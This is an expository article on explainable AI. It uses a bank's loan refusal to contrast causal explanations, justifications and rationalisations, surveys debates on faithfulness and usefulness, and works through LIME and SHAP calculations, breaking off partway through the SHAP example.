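# How AI systems explain their decisions: causes, justifications and usefulness to the person who asks

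## What people ask for when they ask why a system decided something

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to give people understandable accounts of what AI systems do and why. Its early work, in the 1970s and 1980s, concerned expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from explicit if-then rules. Interest revived in the 2010s, when banks, courts and hospitals had begun to rely on models that learn from data and whose workings few people can follow. Researchers have never agreed on what the field's terms mean. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers claimed their models were interpretable but gave different, sometimes conflicting, accounts of what interpretability was and why anyone should want it. Part of the trouble is that a person who asks "why?" may want any of several things.

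Take a bank whose system refuses a loan when the applicant's income is low and the applicant has at least one recent default (a failure to repay a debt on time). One applicant has both, receives a refusal and asks why. The bank could answer in these ways:

- "The system refused your application because your income is low and you have a recent default." This is a *causal explanation*, an account of what actually produced this output.
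- "We assess applications with an automatic rule based on our records of past loans. It takes income and repayment history into account." This is a *background account*. It describes the process, data and rules from which such decisions arise, without saying what tipped this one.
- "People with a low income and a recent default often fail to repay, and lending to them would harm them as well as us." This is a *justification*: reasons for thinking the decision right or acceptable, whether or not they produced it.

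Each answer can be true while another is false or missing. If the bank's records showed that people with low incomes and a recent default repay as reliably as anyone else, the rule would still have produced the refusal, so the causal explanation would be true but the justification would fail. Suppose instead that a programming error made the system refuse everyone from one postcode, including this applicant. The applicant might well be a poor risk, which would make the refusal defensible, but their income and default would not have caused it. If the bank said they had, it would be offering a *rationalisation*, a justification falsely presented as the causal explanation. The background account can be accurate without telling the applicant which fact led to the refusal. It can also be wrong while the causal explanation is right, for example if the bank bought the rule from a vendor and never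 consulted its own records.

Writers on the subject often fail to separate causal explanations from justifications. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, distinguish describing a general process, which they liken to explaining how to bake a cake, from explaining one decision. They first describe the latter as giving "the reasons or justifications for that particular outcome", but then adopt a definition about how particular inputs led to a particular conclusion, which is causal. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, separates justification from causal explanation more clearly, saying that a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how it was reached. The difference matters in practice because people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how it fits with a legal or moral code.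 Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, attribute this point to the computer scientist Ed Felten. The applicant with the rule in front of her, for example, may still ask why a single recent default should count against her. Philosophers disagree about whether a good justification can ever serve as a causal explanation.

### What counts as the cause

Most theories of causation in Miller's survey are based on a counterfactual. Under these theories, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In Miller's informal version of a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if the facts were true and the outcome occurred, the outcome would not have occurred had those facts been different, and the set contains nothing superfluous.

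The loan rule can be written as *refuse = low income AND recent default*. Both conditions hold for the applicant, and changing either one would get the loan approved, so each is by itself an actual cause. The two together pass the first two tests but fail the last, because changing one fact is enough. If the rule used OR instead, changing one fact would leave the refusal in place, and only the pair would pass all the tests. The explanation "because your income is low and you have a recent default" fits both rules, but an applicant who cleared the default would get the loan only under the first rule.

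A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the input would have changed the output. It distinguishes the two rules, because "without the recent default, we would have approved the loan" is true under AND and false under OR. A *feature attribution*, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output, may not distinguish them. Income and default are interchangeable within each rule, so a method that divides all the responsibility and treats interchangeable inputs equally gives each of them half under both rules.

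People seldom want the full list of causes. According to the research that Miller reviews, they ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, often without saying what the other thing is. The default fully answers "Why did you refuse me, when my neighbour earns the same and got a loan?", because income is common to both cases. The answer to "Why now, when you lent to me last year?" is whatever has changed since. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, drawing on the law, similarly propose that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases got different decisions or two different cases got the same one.

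### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

The loan rule is short enough for the applicant to work through with her own figures. It therefore meets the strictest of Lipton's tests of transparency, which requires that a person can follow every calculation from the inputs to the result in reasonable time. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should prefer such models. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and she reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts just as accurately.

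When a model is too complicated to read or its owner keeps it secret, people have to make do with a *post-hoc explanation*, which the system itself or a separate method produces after the output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes how a model functions internally from how it behaved. Rudin warns that a second model built to imitate the first can match its outputs while using different inputs. If postcode correlates closely with income and default in the bank's area, an imitation could reproduce nearly every refusal from postcodes alone, even though the bank's rule doesn't use them.

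The distinction between the two sorts of model is not always clear. A rule list with thousands of entries is too long to be useful to a reader, and Lipton points out that it may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other.

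Research on post-hoc explanation deals mostly with two set-ups. In one, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse") gives the output and a separate method explains it. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on inputs close to the case being explained. In the other set-up, a language model explains its own output. A loan officer might paste an application into a chatbot, ask for a recommendation and then ask for the reason. The reply is a *self-explanation*, the model's own written account of why it gave that output. Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before they answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats highlighted input words, free-text explanations and chains of thought as different forms of explanation, each with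 its own strengths and limits.

A model's explanation of its own decision calls for care because it reads like testimony. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model has no access to the internal process behind its output and produces the explanation the same way it produced the answer. The explanation can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), self-explanations helped other models predict what the explaining model would do on altered inputs, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. The same paper describes a driving dilemma in which a model's behaviour contradicted its explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

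### Faithful, plausible, useful

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing it seems to its readers. *Usefulness*, which Sun and others call utility, is how much it helps a particular person with a particular task. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the output was correct, and a faithful explanation of a bad decision will contain bad reasons. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's warning against confusing faithfulness with a sound argument for the right answer. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to be wrong on some inputs, and prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for its intended use.

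For any two of these qualities, an explanation can have one and lack the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge could read a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score and take it for the model's actual reasoning. It is also fairly common for an explanation to be faithful but not useful. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that an account that closely follows the computation can be too technical for anyone to act on. A plausible explanation can also be harmful if it makes a wrong output look right.

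Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case in which an explanation is useful but not faithful. A system highlights parts of a text as the grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Both can be right, because the highlights only help a user decide whether to accept an answer and would not help an engineer find the source of an error.

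### What the answer is for

An explanation is therefore useful only relative to a particular person and task. The loan case involves at least five tasks.

A loan officer who sees the system's recommendation has to decide whether to rely on it. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting recommendations that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation is *overreliance*. An explanation that makes the officer agree with the system more often helps only if the extra agreement is with correct recommendations.

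The applicant may want to contest the refusal. Lipton derives two conditions for this. The explanation must rest on claims that can be disproved, and there must be a way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they are false. "You have a recent default" meets the first condition because a bank statement can refute it, but "Your profile did not meet our criteria" does not.

Or the applicant may accept the refusal and want to know how to get a loan next year. She then needs a counterfactual explanation that names something she can change. But acting on such an explanation can make the bank's rule less reliable. Lipton notes that borrowers can raise their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which does not make them any more able to repay.

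The bank's engineers and auditors look for faults, and for them an implausible explanation can be the most valuable kind. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had kept them alive. A more plausible explanation that left out asthma would have hidden this danger.

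Finally, people ask in order to learn. Miller takes this to be the main function of explanation in everyday life, where people who better understand how things happen can predict and influence them. A researcher studying who gets credit needs to understand the general pattern of decisions, which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call global interpretability in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. The refused applicant needs local interpretability, the reasons for one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expect needs to vary with expertise and with the time available, which may be moments for a nurse at a bedside or days for a scientist.

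The person who answers also has purposes, which may differ from these purposes of the person who asks. The bank, for example, may want the applicant to leave satisfied, while she may want the money. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists persuasion among the purposes of human explanations, along with learning, teaching, checking another's understanding and assigning blame. It treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation.

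Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations in Automated Decision-Making*, go furthest in making explanation depend on the asker. In their view, a reason is an explanation only if it bears on the purpose of the question and enables the asker to act in a more informed way. It need only be approximately true. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" doesn't meet this standard, much as "because I said so" doesn't for a child who wanted more sweets. They conclude that nobody can determine for someone else whether something is an explanation. That is too pessimistic for research, because even without access to an applicant's thoughts, an experimenter can observe whether she spots the error in her file.

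### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort studies into three levels by how close each comes to observing that happen. Their scheme helps in reading almost any result about explanations.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task. Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations, or loan officers decide actual applications, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include human-written explanations as a baseline. These studies provide the most direct evidence of usefulness, but they are also the slowest and most expensive to run.

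*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, or read an explanation and a new applicant's details and then predict what the system will do or work out what would have to change for it to approve the loan. The prediction task measures *simulatability*, which here means how well an observer can predict a model's outputs on related inputs (Lipton uses the word for a model simple enough to step through). Lay volunteers are cheaper than doctors, but someone who predicts the system's refusals well in an exercise may still make poor lending decisions.

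*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a proxy for quality, such as the number of conditions in a rule, on the assumption that shorter rules are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this approach is most appropriate when experiments have already shown that people can understand that kind of model, when a method is still immature, or when human experiments would be unethical. Studies in which a language model replaces the volunteers and makes the predictions also belong in this category, although they resemble human-grounded evaluation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these models can make their predictions without using the explanation they are given.

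The scheme ranks evidence about usefulness, and it would be a mistake to use it to rank evidence about faithfulness. If loan officers decide better with an explanation, it does not follow that the explanation describes the system correctly, as the case of the highlighted punctuation shows. Readers cannot judge faithfulness by inspection either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, they would not need the explanation if they already knew how the model worked. Testing faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour or its internal workings.

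## Arguments about whether a justification can stand in for an explanation

Some people dispute that an explanation has to pass such a test. A refused applicant may care more about whether the refusal was right than about what happened inside the bank's system. If so, a good justification might serve her at least as well as a causal explanation. Researchers were already arguing about this when AI programs consisted of hand-written rules.

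### How the two came apart

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, answered the question "why?" by printing the rule it was applying. This was a correct causal explanation, because the rules produced the advice, but it didn't help a doctor who doubted the rule itself. For example, one rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug stains growing teeth, but William Clancey (1983) pointed out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that this reason appeared nowhere in the program.

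William Swartout tried to supply such reasons with XPLAIN (1983). He started from a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug. It could describe its steps in English, such as lowering the dose when a patient had too much calcium in the blood, but it could not explain why they made sense. The programmers had used their medical knowledge to write the code but had not included that knowledge in the program. Swartout gave XPLAIN medical facts, for example that excess calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. He also gave it domain principles, which are general methods such as checking for anything that makes a drug more dangerous and reducing the dose if it is found. XPLAIN combined the two to write the dosing program and recorded how it did so. To justify a step, it followed the record back to the fact and principle behind it.

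In XPLAIN, the justification was also part of the causal explanation, since the principle had produced the rule and the rule produced the advice. But when a model learns from data, training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down a principle from which those numbers follow, so anyone who wants to justify an output has to look for reasons elsewhere.

Some designers of recommender systems were happy to let a justification stand in for an explanation. In *Tagsplanations*, Jesse Vig, Shilad Sen and John Riedl (2009) distinguished a description, which reveals the mechanism behind a recommendation, from a justification, which gives the user a way of thinking about it that may differ from the mechanism. Their system justified film recommendations by showing how well certain tags fitted the film and how much the user seemed to like films with those tags,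 whichever algorithm had picked the film. They argued that the real mechanism might be too complicated or a trade secret, and that designers who don't have to describe it are freer to write something clear. At worst, a misleading account of a film recommendation leads someone to watch a film they don't enjoy.

Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton brought the distinction into machine learning in a 2017 survey, and Miller took it from them. He adopts a definition of interpretability as how well an observer can understand the *cause* of a decision, which excludes justifications.

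### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers of action distinguish explanatory, motivating and normative reasons, a finer division than the one between explanation and justification. *Explanation, Justification, and Responsibility*, the abstract of a talk at the German supercomputing centre HLRS, proposes applying these three terms to AI.

Suppose a human loan officer refuses an applicant because her file shows a default, but the default belongs to someone else with the same name. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. The default gave the officer no such reason, because it wasn't hers. A *motivating reason* is a consideration the person acted on, and his was that she had defaulted. An *explanatory reason* is any fact that helps explain why he acted as he did, whether or not he considered it, such as the mix-up of the files. If he refuses more people just before lunch,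 his hunger is another, though he would never give it as a reason for refusing anyone.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) treats explanatory and motivating reasons as one kind and contrasts them with normative reasons. In its example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish to be tested explains why he gives blood but doesn't justify it, because he knows his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk.

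A loan classifier doesn't regard anything as a reason to refuse a loan, so it has no motivating reasons in the ordinary sense. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, suggest as a rough equivalent the features that causally connect an input to the model's prediction. If a law school's model admits everyone whose combined grades and test score pass a threshold, the combined score is the "motive". For classifiers, little is lost by treating motivating reasons and causes as the same. The distinction is harder to set aside for language models, because they write out considerations that may or may not have affected their answers.

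### Misreporting the cause

Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin, and Babic and Cohen all hold that an account that gets the causes wrong misleads people, however good its reasons. Rudin would not call it an explanation, and suggests "summary of predictions" for a simple model that only imitates a complicated one. She gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A wrong causal account can therefore also lead people to condemn a system for something it doesn't do.

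Babic and Cohen call the explanations that methods such as LIME produce "insincere-by-design" and compare these methods to a court clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that lacking one is the reason. This explanation fits the data and sounds respectable, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. The prisoner may spend a year studying for nothing, and a group that wants to challenge the judge may attack the wrong practice. If the successful prisoners had all worn blue T-shirts, the clerk would have known to ignore the shirts, but an automatic method lacks the background knowledge to do so.

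The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued, in an essay that Babic and Cohen discuss, that the causes of a decision matter less than whether it can be justified. In her view, a bank that cannot tell why its system refused a loan may cite any legitimate reason that is true of the applicant, such as a low credit score, even if that reason did not cause the refusal. Babic and Cohen answer with an example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but tells the other pilot that the gap between them had grown too large. Both are good reasons for slowing down, but the next time they meet thick cloud, the pilot behind won't expect the leader to slow down, and they may collide.

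The example shows that people need the actual cause when they have to predict what a decision-maker will do next. Someone who only wants to know whether a past refusal was fair doesn't have to make a prediction, as the trailing pilot does, so the example doesn't show that this person needs the cause. Babic and Cohen also have to account for judges, whose written reasons are accepted in law without any inquiry into what really moved them. They reply that judges can't be obliged to give their real motives, because they often cannot know them and nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Designers of algorithms, however, can choose a model that lets people see what caused its decisions.

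### What a refused person is owed

Three years later, with Savulescu, the same two authors gave justification the larger role. Babic and colleagues argue that people need a justification for an automated decision and that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient. Their position changed less than this suggests, because they still favour readable models where these work and still reject post-hoc methods, which are meant to give the cause of a decision but in their view give neither that nor a moral reason. But they now stress that models of images, genetic data or medical records are often too complex to read. They conclude that people should write the justifications for such models themselves and test them by moral argument.

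Part of their case is that trust doesn't require understanding. Doctors trusted paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical trials supported its use and regulators had approved it. Understanding can also destroy trust. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned this would stop trusting the system. This is a good argument against equating transparency with trustworthiness, but it also shows why people want causal explanations, because without one nobody would have found out that the car affected the decision.

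Babic and colleagues' main case is Tom, who is 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. The first fifty places go to white patients in their fifties and in poor health, and the other fifty go to Black patients in their twenties and in good health. Judging whether Tom's place is fair would require comparing the patients' need, their chances of a successful transplant and the years of life they might gain, and insisting that race play no part. A list of the features that lowered his score wouldn't settle the question. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how the queue's outcome could justify it. They allow that someone might defend its process if a coin toss had decided every place, although they think a lottery is normally the wrong way to allocate organs.

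Both "race played no part" and "a coin toss decided it" are claims about causes. A justification that appeals to the process depends on an accurate account of that process, so it cannot fully replace a causal explanation. Babic and colleagues come close to conceding this in their analogy with an appeal court, which reviews the quality of a trial judge's reasons and leaves the motives alone, but would want to know if the judge had taken a bribe. They also say that a misleading narrative makes a justification worse.

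Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, likewise treat explanation as a part of justification. They find that the law makes officials give reasons for four purposes: to improve the decision, to let people challenge it, to respect the people on both sides as agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Most of these depend on pressure on a human being, who decides more carefully if she knows she will have to defend the result. A machine isn't under this pressure, so explanations written for the people affected by its decisions mainly strengthen the decision-maker's authority, which makes them a risk if they win acceptance for bad decisions. Babic and colleagues give a partial answer, which is that the people who must justify a machine's decisions do stop and think, even if the machine doesn't. They may notice, for example,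 that a policy of treating the sickest patients turns away far more Black patients than white ones. This works only if the people who write the justifications have the power to change the system.

#### The French admissions system

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, care more about whether the person affected can accept the reasons for a decision than about whether those reasons are good in the abstract. A loan applicant who hears that her income fell below a threshold may ask who chose the threshold. The justification is the policy behind it, for example that the bank sets the threshold to avoid lending people more than they can safely repay.

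One classification, which draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, sorts explanations and justifications into four models. Technical accounts rest on scientific soundness, norm-oriented ones on laws or moral standards, expressive ones on motives and values, and communicative ones on an exchange of arguments. Explanation and justification can differ within each model. For example, a norm-oriented explanation has to name the norms the designers actually followed, but a norm-oriented justification can cite any norm the system complies with, even one that played no part in its design.

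Their test case is university admission in France. Since 2018, school-leavers have applied through a national platform, Parcoursup, which uses a well-known matching algorithm to pair students with courses. Universities set their own criteria, and some sort applications by hand while others use local software. A second platform, Monmaster, handles master's courses. About 23,000 people a year appeal to the regional authorities over a rejection or a place on a waiting list. Programme managers may receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period, so most applicants get a standard reply.

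Tajouri and colleagues find that the answers fail under all four models:

- **Technical:** The ministry's help service describes the algorithm, while applicants want advice on which courses to list.
- **Norm-oriented:** Officials reply that the system is legal. Few applicants dispute this. Their complaint is that good students deserve a place on the course they want.
- **Expressive:** The ministry values efficient matching, but families see a faceless procedure that ignores their child's merits.
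- **Communicative:** Applicants have almost no opportunity to argue their case with the people who decide.

According to Allouche and Espagno-Abadie's *Contester Parcoursup* (2024), on which Tajouri and colleagues rely, regulations forbid universities to select master's students by grades. The director of one law programme said it selected by grades anyway. Monmaster then gives the applicant's "satisfactory level" as the ground for refusal, when successful applicants had an "excellent" level. These applicants get neither a true account of the cause nor a convincing justification, and Tajouri and colleagues note that most ask for both.

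The study does not test whether better justifications would satisfy anyone, and acceptance is a risky standard for judging them. In Tajouri and colleagues' own example, a company's software rejects everyone who lives outside a wealthy neighbourhood, and the company says that it hires locally to support the community. Many people would accept this reason, including some applicants from poorer or minority families who were rejected because of where they live.

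### People explain themselves badly too

If human experts also give inaccurate accounts of their decisions, it may seem unfair to demand more accurate ones from a machine. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, applies this argument to scientific research. Oh cites experiments by Merim Bilalić and colleagues in which chess players said they were looking for a better solution while their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the one they had already found. People trust such experts because their judgements have proved reliable, even though their explanations are partly reconstructions. Oh argues that scientists can trust post-hoc methods on the same terms, as long as they state where the approximation fails and test what it suggests. Oh calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within acknowledged limits.

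The argument involves three functions. *f(X)* is the natural phenomenon, *h\*(X)* is what the model has learned about it, and *p\*(X)* is the simpler approximation that serves as the explanation. Critics compare *p\** with *h\**. Oh replies that scientists ultimately want to know about *f*. If an attribution method suggests that a protein matters to a diagnosis, biologists can test it, and a successful test adds to medical knowledge even if the method described the model imperfectly.

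This defence is reasonable within the limits Oh states. It covers openly available predictive models in science, and excludes generative models and any method that does no better than chance. It doesn't apply to the loan applicant. An economist who studies why borrowers default is interested in *f*, and an imperfect account of the bank's model may still give her a good hypothesis. But the applicant is asking about *h\**, because it produced the decision to refuse her.

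The evidence about people is stronger than the chess example suggests. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the far-right pair to the far-left one by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

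In another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson report, students read about a woman applying for a job and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied details between readers, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at the interview, to measure how each detail affected the ratings. Except for ratings of intelligence, the students' reports of what had influenced them bore little relation to the measured effects. Their reports closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own judgements by drawing on common beliefs about what would be a plausible reason, without looking inward at all.

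Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting every later sign of suspicion. The rest of the time they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only this face had, such as earrings. Their explanations for swapped and unswapped faces were about equally specific, emotional and confident.

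These experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence about causes, even when it comes from the person who made the decision. They do not show that people are always wrong about their reasons. The stockings were identical and little depended on the choice of a face, so participants may have had few real reasons to report. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right whenever the true cause was also a plausible one. For example, a loan officer who has just read about a default probably knows that it influenced him.

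The comparison with experts supports relying on the *judgements* of a system with a good record, because that is what people do with experts. It does not support trusting the system's explanations, which remain as doubtful as the chess players' reports however good the record is. Babic and Cohen also point out that a bank can choose a more readable model, whereas nobody can replace a judge's mind with a more readable one. Oh similarly concedes that researchers can inspect an AI system's internal states in a way they cannot inspect a human expert's thinking.

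Human unreliability is therefore a reason not to take either kind of account on trust. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by comparing people's choices, without relying on their explanations. A bank can easily test its system in the same way, by resubmitting an application with one fact changed and comparing the decisions.

### What an account lets people do

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge a language model's explanations by whether they help people decide and act well, which they call actionability. They suggest three uses. A model could put the output of a technical explanation method into plain words for non-specialists. It could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Or several models could generate arguments for different views before a group of people decides. They say the doctor would do best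 to treat the text as an argument to weigh, not as a report of how the model reasoned.

They warn about acting on unfaithful explanations, so they hold that an explanation must still reflect the causes, and that actionability adds to faithfulness but cannot replace it. They also warn that when a model puts technical findings into plain words, it may invent causal claims, and they ask for a checking step.

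The two halves of this position are hard to reconcile. A doctor who reads that a blood test counts against pneumonia can check the test, so it doesn't matter how the model arrived at the argument. The main danger for her is that the model leaves something out, such as a detail in the notes that led it to favour a diagnosis. The applicant who plans to reapply and the pilot who follows another aircraft are at greater risk, because their plans will fail if the stated cause was not the real one. How faithful an explanation needs to be seems to depend on how much the person's next step relies on the system's behaviour and how far they can check the reasons without the system. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose experiments that would compare people's decisions with and without such explanations, but their opinion paper reports none.

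### The loan refusal, four ways

The disagreements are easier to see on the loan refusal, supposing that the bank's records bear out its rule about low incomes and recent defaults. The bank might tell the applicant any of the following:

- **True account, good reasons:** The rule refused her because of her income and default, and the bank tells her so.
- **True account, bad reasons:** A programming error refused everyone from her postcode, and the bank admits it.
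- **False account, good reasons:** The postcode error refused her, but the bank cites her income and default.
- **False account, bad reasons:** The postcode error refused her, but the bank cites a recent change of job, which according to its own records has nothing to do with repayment.

The table applies each view to these answers. Oh's argument appears as it would look if someone extended it from science to lending.

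| The bank's answer | The causes must be right | People are owed a justification | Tested post-hoc accounts are acceptable | What counts is what she can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True account, good reasons | Acceptable | Acceptable, because of the repayment records | Acceptable | She can clear the default and reapply |
| True account, bad reasons | A good explanation of a bad decision | The reason given cannot support the refusal | Informative, because it exposes a flaw | She can demand a new decision |
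| False account, good reasons | A rationalisation that hides the error | Disputed | Wrong about the system, though it may be right about borrowers | She clears the default and the system refuses her again |
| False account, bad reasons | Misleading, but easier to challenge | Fails, although better reasons exist | Fails | She stays in a job she dislikes for nothing |

The disputed entry is the one that matters. The bank's answer seems acceptable on Hadfield's view, since the income and default are real and are legitimate grounds for refusal. Babic and colleagues could accept the same facts as a justification for the refusal, but not as its cause. They would also have to ask whether anybody can defend a process that rejects people by mistake.

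The bank could avoid the deception by admitting what it doesn't know. Babic and Cohen suggest that the clerk could honestly have said that he did not know why the judge refused parole, but that the decision was defensible on several grounds. The bank could likewise say that it doesn't know why the system refused her, but that her income and default would have justified a refusal. That answer would be a justification rather than a rationalisation. It may be enough if she only wants to know whether it was reasonable to refuse her, but it won't tell her how to get a loan next year.

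A justification will not uncover the error either. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, a reason he never uses against white defendants. Each sentence looks acceptable on its own, and the discrimination appears only when someone compares them. Similarly, the bank could keep finding acceptable grounds for each refusal until someone from that postcode applied with a high income and no defaults, or an auditor counted the refusals by area.

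## Explanations computed from outside the model: proofs and checks

Most post-hoc methods automate the test of changing one fact in an application and comparing the decisions. They feed the model altered inputs and summarise how its outputs change, without looking inside it. The best known are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search. Their summaries of the same refusal can differ even when all are correct.

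### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. It works as follows:

1. LIME breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. It makes many copies of the input and removes a random selection of parts from each.
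3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model, which is a weighted sum of a few of the parts, to these outputs. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

The fit minimises the sum of π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² over all copies *z*, where *f* is the original model, *g* is the linear imitation and π(*z*) is the weight from step 4.

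In the loan case, the two parts are the low income and the default, which make four combinations. The rule refuses only the combination with both (output 1 for refusal, 0 for approval). If all four combinations count equally, the best linear fit is 0.5 × low income + 0.5 × default − 0.25. This fit gives the two problems equal importance, but it predicts 0.75 for the applicant instead of the true output of 1, because no weighted sum can reproduce an AND exactly.

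Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the imitation fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. The explanation also depends on the choice of parts. A list of image patches, for example, can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) pointed out that the fitting adds uncertainty of its own, because LIME draws its copies at random.

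### SHAP: dividing up the output

LIME belongs to a family of methods that explain an output as a starting value plus a contribution from each input. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a credit model that starts at 0.4, adds 0.2 for a low income and 0.3 for recent defaults, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job. The resulting risk score of 0.8 is above the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses the loan.

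*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that only one way of setting the contributions has three desirable properties. The contributions and the starting value add up exactly to the output. An absent input contributes nothing. And if the model changes so that an input makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution doesn't fall. These contributions are the Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a total among the players in a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee called their method SHAP.

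To compute Shapley values in the simplest version, start from a comparison case, the *baseline*. Switch its inputs to the applicant's values one at a time and note how much each switch changes the output. The order can matter, so do this for every possible order and average the results. As a formula, the value for input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

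where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. The term *v*(*S*) is the output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

With two inputs, each fraction is ½. Suppose first that the baseline applicant has neither problem. Switching income before the default changes nothing, because the rule refuses only people with both problems. Switching it after the default changes the output from 0 to 1. Income therefore gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, and the default gets 0.5 by the same reasoning.

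Now suppose the baseline applicant has a low income but no default. Both applicants have low incomes, so switching income changes nothing in either order, and income gets 0. Switching the default changes the output from 0 to 1 in either order, so the default gets 1.

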